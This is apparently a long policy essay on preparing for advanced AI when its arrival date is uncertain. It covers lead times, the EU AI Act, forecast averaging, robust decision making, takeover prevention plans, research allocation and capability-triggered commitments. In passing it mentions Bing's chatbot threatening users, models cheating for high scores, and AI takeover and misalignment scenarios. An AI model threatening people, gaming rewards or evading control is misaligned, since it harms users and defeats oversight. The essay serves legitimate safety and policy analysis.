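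People who judge by present systems have the opposite problem, because the limits they see keep changing. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses Pinker, a psychologist, of finding further progress implausible at each generation of GPT models since 2019. Alexander is arguing against Pinker, so his summary is hardly neutral, but the pattern matches what happened to forecasts from GPT-5's launch.

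### Harms that already exist

Critics also object that talk of superintelligence uses up legislators' limited time and newspapers' limited space. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* asks who approves a system's deployment, who checks its output and who answers for it when something goes wrong. An unreliable system with too much authority can do serious harm even if it has no ambitions of its own. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* adds that the public treats people inside AI companies as the natural experts on the danger, even though their warnings also advertise how powerful their products are. On this view, a catastrophe that may never happen usually gets more attention than a worker whom a faulty program has rejected for a job.

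Some decisions force a choice between addressing distant AI risks and addressing present ones. Money granted for research on AI takeover, for example, could have paid for a study of biased hiring software. But it is hard to test whether concern about distant risks has reduced action on present ones overall, and the people who demand evidence before any action have used that demand against both. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford centre, who dismissed rules on AI discrimination because there had not been "massive evidence" of it. Campaigners against present harms may therefore gain little if lawmakers stop listening to warnings about the future. Lovely, in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a Slovene version of an article for MIT Technology Review, likewise suggests that a decline of the pessimists would help people who want faster development more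 than it would help AI ethicists.

Many measures also address both present harms and forecast risks. An incident register can record both a wrongful arrest caused by face recognition and a break-in by an AI agent. People who doubt forecasts of superintelligence can still support regulation. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on deepfakes, job losses or other harms from present AI.

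### Lead times

For people who plan from the trajectory, the central fact is that measures take time. Suppose a government starts work on a rule today and the rule takes effect in 24 months. If the best time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles six times in between, and the rule meets systems with 64 times today's horizon. If it doubles every seven months, the rule meets systems with about 11 times today's horizon. Other lead times give these multiples:

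| Lead time | Growth at a 4-month doubling time | Growth at a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |
| 48 months | 4,096 times | 116 times |

If the best systems now have a horizon of one working week, their horizon will be either more than a year of work or about two and a half months of work when the 24-month rule takes effect.

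The same calculation shows when a government must start preparing. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. With a 24-month lead time and a four-month doubling time, the government must start when the horizon is 2.6 hours. The best models had passed that point by the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Lovely, David Sacks, President Trump's chief AI adviser, responded to that release by saying that the doomers' predictions had been wrong. An observer looking only at that month's products would have found it hard to disagree, but a government that had not yet started preparing might already have been late.

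Some rules, though, remain useful as time horizons grow. A duty to report a break-in within three days works as well for a system with 64 times the horizon, just as a nutrition label works for foods invented after the law passed. A rule that lists particular tests or techniques goes out of date much sooner. The two forecasts in the table differ by a factor of six at 24 months and by a factor of 35 at 48 months. If a measure takes longer to put in place, a government has to start it earlier and with less knowledge of the systems it will have to handle.

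### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI by intended use. It banned a few uses, imposed strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as recruitment and credit scoring, and left most others alone. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had no single intended use because people could use it for recruitment, homework or poetry. Lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models to a bill they were already negotiating. They reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal. Between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the best time horizon grew roughly fiftyfold.

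Both sides can use this history. Narayanan and Kapoor would recognise the danger of fixing categories too soon, since the draft's main category did not fit the most important new product. But the Commission had written its rules mostly for the AI of its day rather than from a bold forecast, so its mistake was closer to the kind that comes from planning around present systems. Someone who had extrapolated from GPT-3, which was already public, might have asked how the draft would apply to a system with many uses.

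The early start still helped. Lawmakers agreed on rules for general-purpose models about a year after ChatGPT's release because they already had a bill, negotiators and a timetable. If the Commission had begun only when ChatGPT was released and taken just as long, the deal would have come in the summer of 2025. Some of the 2021 text also lasted well, such as the requirement to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, which could be written without knowing how the machine worked.

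The addition used computing power as a rough proxy for risk. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can change that figure without a new law. Casper and colleagues agree that computing power is a poor measure of risk but think it may be the only workable one until governments can test models themselves. Although the Act's draft had not anticipated chatbots, the EU did best in their February 2025 comparison of seven jurisdictions, fully meeting nine of their 15 evidence-gathering goals and partly meeting five more. The United Kingdom met one.

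### Evidence that arrives too late

Lead times would matter less if clear evidence of danger came early. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" because such evidence may come late, and some kinds of danger cause no visible harm before a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before the tenth killed its crew, and Casper and colleagues say the successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes were weak evidence of safety, since a shuttle that failed on one flight in four would still have had about an 8% chance of completing nine in a row.

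AI Futures Project makes a similar point with the economist Tyler Cowen's account of opinion about COVID-19 on 3 March 2020. Some people extrapolated from the growth in cases and expected a pandemic. Others noted that most alarming scenarios do not come true and wanted more proof that the virus would spread outside China as it had inside. The second group's method usually works, but cases were growing quickly, and the proof they wanted would arrive only once the pandemic was under way.

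Evidence about AI also has gaps that time alone won't fill. In February 2023 users found that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other developers lost the chance to learn from it. Casper and colleagues add that lawyers typically advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opposing lawyer may find the documents. Companies therefore have good reasons not to produce the evidence that a government might wait for.

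Casper and colleagues also compare calls for "evidence-based AI policy" with the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' long campaigns for more research before any regulation. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models, he said rules must rest on empirical evidence. Five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent call for evidence-based policy had industry ties that it did not disclose. This is a good reason to read such calls carefully, but it does not refute them, because honest scientists also ask for more data. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which waiting turned out badly, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan chose encryption, where acting too hastily turned out badly.

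Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is a comparison with an asteroid. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. More observations resolved the uncertainty, and nobody had to build a defence. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if its true probability may be zero and research could show whether it is. They count catastrophic misalignment as speculative and would respond to it with research before restrictions. In such a case, an advanced AI acts against its developers' intentions with disastrous results. The AI Futures Project denies that the category of speculative risks makes sense. Narayanan and Kapoor give nuclear war as an example of a risk that is not speculative, but Metaculus forecasts of its chance before 2050 also vary widely. A quarter are below 16%, and another quarter are above 40%.

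The asteroid example is more useful for thinking about timing. Astronomers could wait because they already had telescopes, knew when the asteroid would arrive, and expected an answer years before then. AI researchers have weaker instruments and don't know when advanced AI will arrive. This is a strong reason to fund better instruments now, as both sides argue, but those instruments may not provide an answer in time.

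A government that plans to act after the first disaster may also be unable to do so. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, Garton Ash (2026) cites a Chatham House paper that argues countries will coordinate on AI only after a major crisis, and he fears that even a crisis would not be enough.

### Small probabilities of enormous harm

A planner who may have to act without proof needs a way to reject bad proposals. A common method is to multiply the size of a harm by its probability. A measure that costs C and would reduce the risk of a disaster by a fraction r is worth its price when p × r × D is greater than C, where p is the disaster's probability and D is its cost. For example, a $1 billion programme that cuts the risk of a $10 trillion disaster by 1% is worth it if the disaster's probability is above 1%. If the disaster would cost a hundred times as much, the probability only has to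 be above 0.01%. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero is enough, so this method can justify almost any measure that reduces the risk.

The probabilities have little basis. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that there is neither a record of similar events nor a precise model from which to calculate them, so estimates can vary by orders of magnitude. Garton Ash reports that Hinton, for example, settled on even odds of extinction because he had no idea how to work out the true figure.

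This objection defeats the argument from infinite loss, but not every argument for preparing. Most people who worry about AI are not relying on a one-in-a-million chance. About half of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. A sceptic may cut that 10% to 1% and still find the $1 billion programme about worth its price. Sarma and colleagues also note that defence planners prepare for plausible, serious attacks without first agreeing on how likely they are.

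A better safeguard is to ask whether the measure would reduce the risk. Enormous stakes multiply the damage from a measure that increases the risk as much as the benefit of one that reduces it, so their size doesn't determine which of two opposite policies is safer. Narayanan and Kapoor think limits on who may develop AI could increase the risk, by concentrating power and leaving defenders without good tools. *AI is not normal technology* takes the opposite view of AI but also concludes that the West should not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up.

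### Races and false alarms

Forecasts can also change what they predict. In 1939 Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The warning helped start the American bomb project, but Germany turned out not to have come close to building one. A government or company that believes a rival will have superintelligence in two years has a similar reason to hurry. ITWeb adds that once people see AI as unstoppable, questions about cost and accountability start to sound like resistance to progress.

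If forecasters kept quiet, AI companies would still make their own forecasts and have commercial reasons to race, so silence would mostly leave the public uninformed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, argues that a society which refuses to look at where AI is heading can only react to it. He co-founded one of the companies in the race, but the point holds for anyone outside them. Forecasts have also supported calls for restraint, including Christiano's. Much depends on the response a forecast encourages. "China will have AGI by 2028" encourages readers only to race faster. Sarma and colleagues would prefer forecasters to estimate how the dates change under different policies, which would at least show what slowing down might achieve.

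False alarms can also make later warnings less credible. Jeffrey Ding, who studies how countries adopt technology, says in Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* that people around him have been saying AGI is two years away since 2017: "It's always two years away from being two years away." If an official warns of a crisis by 2028 and none comes, people may not listen to her in 2030, when she has better evidence.

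A year without a disaster does not show that a warning was wrong. Even if a forecaster is right that a disaster has a 10% chance of happening each year, there is a 59% chance of five years without one. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, were surprised that GPT-5's poor reception persuaded people of their view, and asked how reliable those people's evidence could have been if one product changed their minds. Successful preparation can also make a warning look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years before 2000 correcting software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong as a result, and many people decided there had never been a problem.

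The damage from a false alarm also depends on what the person raising it asked for. If an official gets money for a testing laboratory and AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, the country can still use the laboratory to test whatever AI exists. But if she gets a ban on new models and is wrong, many people will remember that they lost something they valued.

### Google DeepMind's stated assumptions

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Rohin Shah and colleagues, April 2025) shows one way to use forecasts without depending on a date. It is a plan for preventing severe harm from AI as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan starts with assumptions about the future, and each assumption shapes the research.

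Shah and colleagues assume that AI will keep coming from today's methods, with more computing power and data, so they can test safeguards on existing models, as Christiano proposed in 2016. They also assume that AI will not stop at human ability, so their methods for supervising it have to work when the supervisor is less capable than the system. They plan to have AI help people judge AI's output. They consider very capable AI plausible by 2030 but don't commit to a date, so they prefer measures that developers could adopt quickly if necessary. They think AI might speed up its own development. They also assume approximate continuity, meaning that capability will not jump unless inputs such as computing power and research effort also rise sharply. They leave the risks of far more advanced systems for later because they expect researchers to see those systems coming and understand them better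 by then.

Continuity is the most important assumption, but it offers less protection than it seems to, because it relates capability to inputs rather than to time. If AI takes over research and the effective number of researchers grows a hundredfold in a few months, capability could rise very quickly without violating the assumption, and a rule with a 24-month lead time would take effect too late. Irving's phase shift could also happen while capability rises perfectly smoothly, at the point where people can no longer assess the work.

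Writing the assumptions down lets other people notice when one of them fails. A large jump in ability with no matching increase in computing power or research effort would count against continuity, and a leading model built with a very different method would count against the first assumption. In either case, Google DeepMind would have a clear reason to revise its plan, and outsiders could ask why if it did not. The official can do the same for her laboratory. If her design assumes that only a few companies with enormous data centres can build dangerous systems, she should write that beside the budget, because a cheap model with the same abilities would mean that dangerous systems could be built in places she was not inspecting.

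## Choosing a plan when the date is uncertain

An official preparing a budget can state most of her assumptions, but if she names a year for the arrival of advanced AI, half her advisers will disagree with it. In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord argues that planners should prepare for the whole range of years that informed people find credible instead of looking for the right one.

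### Why the range should be wide

Ord starts from the fact that equally clever and well-informed experts still give dates decades apart. Anyone who settles on a range of only a few years therefore has to assume that nearly everyone else is wrong. But when two equally good judges disagree, each should expect the other to be right about half the time.

Many individual forecasters also give very wide ranges. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each estimated when AI would be able to replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their probability distributions overlapped considerably, and Ord thinks averaging the three would be a reasonable choice for a planner. A commenter on the forum version of Forethought's essay points out that Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195.

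Ord's distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. It implies about a 10% chance that transformative AI will arrive before the official's laboratory opens. Kokotajlo's curve from early 2026 implied about a 28% chance that his milestone would arrive by then. If the official trusted both men equally and ignored the difference between their milestones, she would use the average, 19%.

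New evidence still changes an average like this, but less than it changes the boldest forecast in it. If the official replaced Kokotajlo's 28% with 50%, the middle of the AI Futures Project's November range, her average would rise to 30%. She should give the two forecasts equal weight only if she has no good reason to trust one of them more. Someone who had seen the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment might have such a reason, but the official has not seen it.

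Ord counts AI as transformative only if it could take over the world if it were misaligned. Another commenter objects that this is vague, since people could argue for years about whether AI had reached that point. Ord accepts this but prefers a vague milestone that tracks the deadline for solving alignment. With a precise milestone, such as automating 99% of remote jobs, forecasters would have to work out how hard the last 1% are to automate, and then how the resulting date relates to the dangers. Ord's choice suits someone setting a deadline, but it would work badly in a law because a court would need to know whether AI had reached the milestone.

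### Two ways to misuse uncertainty

Ord expects some ministers to take "we don't know" as permission to assume whichever date they like. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but plans as if it won't because experts also consider no eruption credible.

Others will want to wait until the uncertainty clears up. Ord thinks it probably won't until transformative AI is nearly here, when only crude emergency measures will still be possible.

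In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Ord said the mayor should instead start on both an evacuation plan and earthworks to defend against the lava. If the volcano erupts within a year, the town will have no time to build earthworks and will need to evacuate. But it may not erupt for ten years, and a town with only an evacuation plan would have wasted the time it had to build them. Wiblin added that some people in government already expect AI to arrive early, but this has almost no effect on what their governments do.

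### Hedging, and projects that take years

Ord would hedge against early arrival by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early dates than their probability alone justifies, because the world will be least prepared then. He thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little. He worries that people who already work full time on AI risk may hedge too much, and may in effect be betting on an early date.

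If AI comes late, the world will have changed by then. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. By 2035 other companies may lead, and American export controls may have given China 13 years of extra incentive to build its own chip industry. A plan that depends on the current president or the goodwill of the leading company therefore loses value the longer AI takes to arrive. More time can also make a plan more valuable. Ord sees no point in trying to build a European alternative to American AI with two years left, but he thinks it could be the most important project of all with ten.

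Ord's example of a slow project is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The book is still the better choice if, leaving AI's arrival aside, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best quick project. For someone who puts the chance at 50%, it would have to do twice as much good. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, so a slow project can still meet this higher requirement.

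This calculation treats a project as worthless if AI arrives first and leaves out any extra value that quick work has now, while few people are doing it. Ord accepts that this extra value can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI.

### Is work for early dates worth more?

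A commenter on Forethought's essay agrees that the range of dates is wide but thinks most people should concentrate on the early ones. They give full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. Few people are preparing for early dates, so each extra person adds more. Measures are also easier to design for a world much like today's, and early arrival is probably more dangerous. Work done for an early date tends to remain useful if AI comes late, whereas work designed for 2040 may be no help in 2028.

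Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its authors call a rough research note, examines this argument. Leverage here means how much good a given effort does if AI arrives at a given date. The note compares three dates for the full automation of AI research, the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and separates two kinds of benefit:

- benefit from preventing an AI takeover = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of a future without one
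- benefit from improving the future in other ways = gain in its value × chance of avoiding takeover

Forethought estimates that the future without a takeover is worth 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, mainly because a sudden early jump is more likely to leave a few people with extreme power. On that estimate, cutting the chance of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. People who argue for concentrating on early dates usually discuss only the reduction in the chance of takeover, not this difference in value.

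If the official thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, work for 2027 has to reduce the risk 2.6 to 3 times as much as work for 2035. A few experienced researchers and officials may well be able to do that, since they can start immediately and have little competition.

Funders are in a different position. Forethought doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before 2028, because it takes time to build organisations and train researchers. The effective altruism movement, which funds much of the work on AI risk, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its money and people would multiply by between 2.1 and 6 from 2027 to 2035. But governments and other donors would probably also be spending more by then, so each dollar might achieve less.

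Forethought concludes that efforts to prevent a takeover have the most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years, with direct work best suited to the early part of that period and funding to the later part. Efforts to improve the future in other ways have the most leverage if AI takes more than ten years to arrive, because the world is then more likely to avoid a takeover and so benefit from these efforts.

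Some of the estimates behind this are political judgements. Forethought estimates that the future is worth less in the 2045 case mainly because it expects China and other authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. A reader who expects those governments to change, or democracies to decay, could rank the cases differently. The note adds that today's systems may be unusually safe because they learn from human writing, which would make early arrival less dangerous than the commenter assumes. The case for planning around early dates therefore holds for some people but doesn't justify a general rule.

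### A worked example

Suppose the official has a fixed budget and three possible plans. She can spend it all on a sprint of emergency measures, spend it all on building institutions slowly, or split it. She gives AI a 20% chance of arriving early, 40% of arriving in the middle period and 40% of arriving late. The payoffs below are invented, on a scale where 10 is very good:

| Plan | Early (0.2) | Middle (0.4) | Late (0.4) | Expected value | Largest regret |
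|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 4 | 1 | 4.0 | 9 |
| Slow institution-building | 0 | 5 | 10 | 6.0 | 10 |
| Split | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.6 | 3 |

A plan's expected value is its average payoff, weighted by probability. For the split, it is 0.2 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 7 = 6.6. A plan's regret for a given date is the best payoff any plan has for that date minus the plan's own payoff. If AI comes late, the sprint has a payoff of 1 and slow institution-building has a payoff of 10, so the sprint's regret is 9.

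The split does best by both measures here. To see how far that depends on the forecast, let p be the chance of early arrival and suppose the other two dates are equally likely. The expected values are then:

- sprint: 2.5 + 7.5p
- slow institution-building: 7.5 − 7.5p
- split: 6.5 + 0.5p

The split has the highest expected value when p is between about 13% and 57%. If a new model raises the official's estimate from 20% to 50%, she should keep her plan. But if her estimate falls from 15% to 10%, a much smaller change, she should move the whole budget to slow institution-building. In this example, she should therefore choose institution-building at Ord's 10% and the split at Kokotajlo's 28%. The AI Futures Project's November range of 35–65% crosses the upper threshold, so she should split at the low end and sprint at the high end.

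The chance of late arrival also affects which plan is best. If the chance of early arrival stays at 20% but the chance of late arrival rises above 55%, slow institution-building becomes a better plan than the split. An official who followed only the debate over whether AI might arrive next year could miss this.

The split's advantage also depends on the assumption that half the money buys more than half the benefit. Its payoffs are higher than the averages of the other two plans' payoffs, which are 5, 4.5 and 5.5. This is reasonable if the first million spent on an evacuation plan does more good than the tenth. If half the money always bought exactly half the benefit, the split's expected value would be only 5.0, lower than that of slow institution-building. The split would still have the smallest maximum regret, at 5, so someone who wants the best average and someone who wants to avoid the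 worst mistake would choose different plans, even with the same forecast.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed robust decision making, a method for planners who don't trust their probabilities, and set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (RAND, 2003). It is meant for "deep uncertainty", where people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely the possible outcomes are or how much each outcome matters.

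Robust decision making starts with a plan and looks for futures in which it fails, whereas maximising expected value starts with probabilities and looks for the plan with the best average result. The planner uses a computer model to run her plan through hundreds or thousands of futures with different assumptions, finds what the failures have in common, changes the plan to deal with them and runs it again. She wants a plan that does reasonably well across most of the futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. She asks only at the end how likely the remaining failures would have to be before she preferred another plan. The range from 0.13 to 0.57 is an answer of this kind, and she can use it without settling on a probability, as long as she is confident that the true one lies inside it.

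The official can do a simple version by hand. Her laboratory design fails if dangerous AI arrives within three years, so she adds a small team that starts testing models in rented offices within six months. The new design fails if companies refuse to let the team see their models, so she asks for a legal right of access. It still fails if progress stalls and parliament loses interest, so she gives the laboratory useful work on the AI that hospitals and banks already have. Each change costs money, but none requires her to know the date.

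She also needs a varied set of futures to test against. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), at the Centre for Future Generations, wrote five scenarios for this purpose, with possibilities such as a plateau in capabilities, a few companies gaining great power, competition between states, and a rapid takeoff in which AI improves itself. A laboratory that could cope with a takeoff might still fail if a few companies became powerful enough to ignore it.

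The plan chosen can depend on which futures are in the table. Suppose we add a fourth column for AI that arrives within months, in which the sprint scores 20, the split 8 and slow institution-building 0. The split's largest regret rises from 3 to 12, so the sprint now has the lowest, at 9. This happens even if the chance of AI arriving that soon is one in a million, because regret doesn't depend on probability. Lempert and his colleagues avoid the problem partly by looking at the whole pattern of results rather than only the worst one. But someone still has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, which is a rough judgement of probability.

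### Sorting policies by how far they depend on the date

Sarma and colleagues apply the same principle to AI in RAND's 2026 report, though they sort policies by judgement rather than with a model. They begin with a common argument for assuming an early date, that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. If AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the damage will be severe and obvious. If it arrives in 2050, the country will have built expertise and testing capacity earlier than it needed them.

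They find this argument incomplete, because the costs of too much preparation are harder to see. Nobody can count the inventions that a bad rule prevented or the companies that never started. They therefore recommend looking for measures that are useful at any date, and being explicit about which measures are not:

| Policy | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Government expertise, tests of AI systems, tracking of trends, international forums | Whenever AI arrives |
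| Support for research, training and computing infrastructure | Continuously, because stopping and restarting is costly |
| Aggressive safety requirements in the near term | If AI arrives early |
| Waiting to see before adjusting workforce policy | If AI arrives late |

Workforce policy is more complicated than the last row suggests. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government can respond to job losses only if it already has the programs to do so. Better unemployment insurance, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, take years to legislate and set up. The government should therefore build these programs early and decide later how much to spend through them. The mayor could likewise survey the ground for the earthworks before deciding how high to build them.

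The first row is the weak point, because expertise and tests are useful only if they are ready by the time AI arrives. A laboratory that opens a year too late is like slow institution-building in the worked example, which had no benefit when AI came early. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of their preparations would not be finished in time on the shortest credible timelines, and they recommend starting at once with whatever can be done quickly. The official should ask what each measure she labels "robust" will have delivered after six months.

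Sarma and colleagues argue that even if the best measures are useful at any date, forecasts still help officials decide what to watch and when to revisit the policies that do depend on the date, including any triggers for action.

### Two written plans

Most advice about preparing for AI is too general for anyone to say what would be lost by following it if AI came late. Two detailed plans make this easier to judge, and they would require governments to do very different things.

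MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. They assume only a serious chance that AI far smarter than people will arrive within about a decade, so their argument doesn't depend on a specific date. They also argue that alignment is not the only problem, because even if AI does what its owners want, societies will face new weapons, leaders with armies of loyal machines, and arguments about whether AI systems have rights.

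One might answer that aligned superintelligence could solve those problems too. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some will arise before it exists, and that some opportunities to deal with them will close early. Their paper gives a simple model of how an early lead can grow. Suppose two economies follow the same accelerating curve, with size e^(t²) at time t, but one is a single unit of time ahead. Its size relative to the other is

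e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

At t = 1 the leader is about 20 times as large, and at t = 2 about 150 times. A country might accept limits on its power while it is only slightly ahead, but it would have much less reason to do so later. The formula is only an illustration, since no real economy has grown this way.

Much of what governments could do now is fairly ordinary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests installing far-ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, stockpiling advanced protective equipment and tracking new pathogens. It also raises the question of who should be liable when an AI agent does harm, and argues for robust international agreements on the resources of space before anyone can seize them. Such seizures can have lasting effects. Russia's territory, for example, grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better weapons, and the modern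 state still draws much of its power from that land.

If AI comes late, little of the health spending is wasted, because clean air and disease surveillance also help against natural epidemics, though stored masks eventually expire. The legal work is riskier, because a law on the rights of digital minds written in 2027 might be based on mistaken ideas about those minds, and the EU's experience with its AI Act shows how hard it is to change legal categories once negotiations have begun. Governments could reduce the waste by funding research and draft treaties now and leaving detailed legislation for later. A larger weakness is that the list covers so many challenges that a small ministry could spread its staff across all of them and not finish any.

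AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, is a much bigger bet. Its authors think companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years, and that people will lose control of it if the race continues. They recommend a deal between the United States and China, and use a story to show how one could work. In it, the two governments reach an agreement in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, and delay it until 2040. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and inspectors check that everyone follows the rules. The authors stress that they are not predicting the deal, but they do intend the effects that follow from it as predictions.

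AI Futures Project wrote a full story because it thinks most proposals stop looking workable when someone tries to describe, step by step, a plausible world in which they succeed. Lempert and his colleagues look for failures in a similar way, but they examine thousands of futures quickly instead of one in depth. Readers have already raised useful objections to the story. One reader, replying to the project's announcement, doubts that politicians will come to see AI and China as a single problem by 2028, and points out that the story leaves out an American government takeover of the AI companies, which might be more popular with voters.

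The world in the story still changes quickly. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that the economy might still double in size every year. According to the interview's introduction, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. These figures also show how much the plan assumes AI could do even while governments were holding it back.

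If advanced AI comes late, Plan A could waste a great deal. Zvi reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the loudest objection, and in some ways the best, is that superintelligence is not coming soon and so does not justify large sacrifices. Some of the sacrifices would be smaller in that case, because a limit on capability restrains nobody if AI never gets near it. But companies would still have given away their research, governments would still be paying inspectors, and the two powers would have spent diplomatic effort they could have used elsewhere. Officials with authority over every large data centre might also be reluctant to give it up.

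The plan favours an agreement soon because it is uncertain how much time is left. Parts of the plan are worth starting even for someone who disagrees with its date. An agreement in 2029 would need ways to check that both sides were keeping it, and these take time to invent. Ord told Wiblin that during the Cold War the Americans and Soviets eventually thought of sawing bombers in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. He complains that many people who call verification of an AI deal impossible have spent less than a day thinking about it. Research on verification requires a smaller commitment than the deal itself, and if advanced AI comes late, researchers will have had longer to get it right.

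A government could therefore begin with most of MacAskill and Moorhouse's list and the research that Plan A requires, and postpone the costly restrictions. Supporters of Plan A might reply that a government which waits for proof will never reach the restrictions in time. That worry is fair, and it is a reason to negotiate the text of a deal before either side is ready to sign. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a reader's review, predicts that the plan will change in any case as people learn how difficult alignment is.

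### A researcher's version of the choice

AI safety researchers have to divide their time in much the same way. They can work on problems that current models have, such as cheating to get a high score, or on those they expect only in later models, such as supervising work that no person can judge. Work on current models gives quick results and is most useful if advanced AI comes soon and resembles them. Work on later problems is most useful if there is time to finish it, or if AI passes human ability and the familiar methods stop working, as Irving fears.

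Suppose a research group has ten people, and each person added to a problem contributes less than the one before. Say n people produce √n units of progress. Let q be the chance that the problems of current models turn out to matter, and 1 − q the chance that later problems matter instead. Expected progress is highest when the ratio of people on current problems to people on later ones is (q/(1 − q))². If q is 60%, that puts about seven people on current problems and three on later ones. If q is 80%, the split is about nine and one. The square root is only a guess about how research works, but unless one case is certain, somebody should be working on the less likely one.

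In his interview with Wiblin, Ord recommends that people specialise and that the balance come from the field as a whole, so each researcher needn't divide every week seven to three. A researcher who understands a company's latest model and has access to it should probably work on that model. A student who will finish a doctorate in five years has more reason to choose a problem that will matter later. Both should look at what other people are doing. If nearly everyone in the field is planning for AI in two years, even someone who shares that forecast may add more by working on what happens if it is wrong.

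Some methods that are useful now may stop working later. Many of today's models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a chance to notice a dangerous plan. Ord considers this an extraordinary and unexpected advantage for safety. He thinks research that made AI more capable by making its reasoning unreadable could be among the most harmful ever done. A group that builds better ways to monitor written reasoning is betting that developers will keep it readable. The group can hedge by having one or two people find out what could still be monitored if it becomes unreadable.

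Researchers can also test work on later problems now. To study how people might supervise an AI more capable than they are, researchers can have a weak model supervise a stronger one, then check the result against answers the weak model never saw. This is an imperfect stand-in, since the models may share blind spots that people don't have. But it lets researchers discard bad ideas early, and if advanced AI arrives before they finish, they will at least have a method that somebody has tried.

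## Rules triggered by measured capabilities, and how they worked in 2026

A planner who can't predict when AI will reach a given ability can still decide now what she will do when it does. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, called this an if-then commitment in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer names a dangerous capability, a test that would detect it and the action that must follow. For example, if a model could talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to delay the model until safeguards ensured that ordinary users couldn't get that help.

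People who expect AGI in 2028 and people who expect it in 2070 can accept the same commitment to restrict AI only when a test detects danger, without first agreeing on timelines, because those who expect AGI late also expect the restrictions to come late. Such a commitment won't hold back harmless AI, which should reassure people who worry about premature rules. A developer that has already agreed what to do should also lose less time arguing when the test result comes in. All of this depends on the test giving enough warning and on the developer keeping its word.

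### The two company frameworks

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Under the policy, if tests showed that a model needed a higher level, Anthropic would not release it until the matching safeguards were in place. It would also pause development if its models' capabilities grew faster than its ability to keep them safe. Other companies later published voluntary policies of their own.

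The thresholds became more specific over time. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* describes the March 2025 thresholds. Anthropic would add security protections before releasing a model that could help a moderately resourced state program develop chemical or biological weapons. It would respond similarly to a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, or that sped up AI development too much. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic sets that last threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development.

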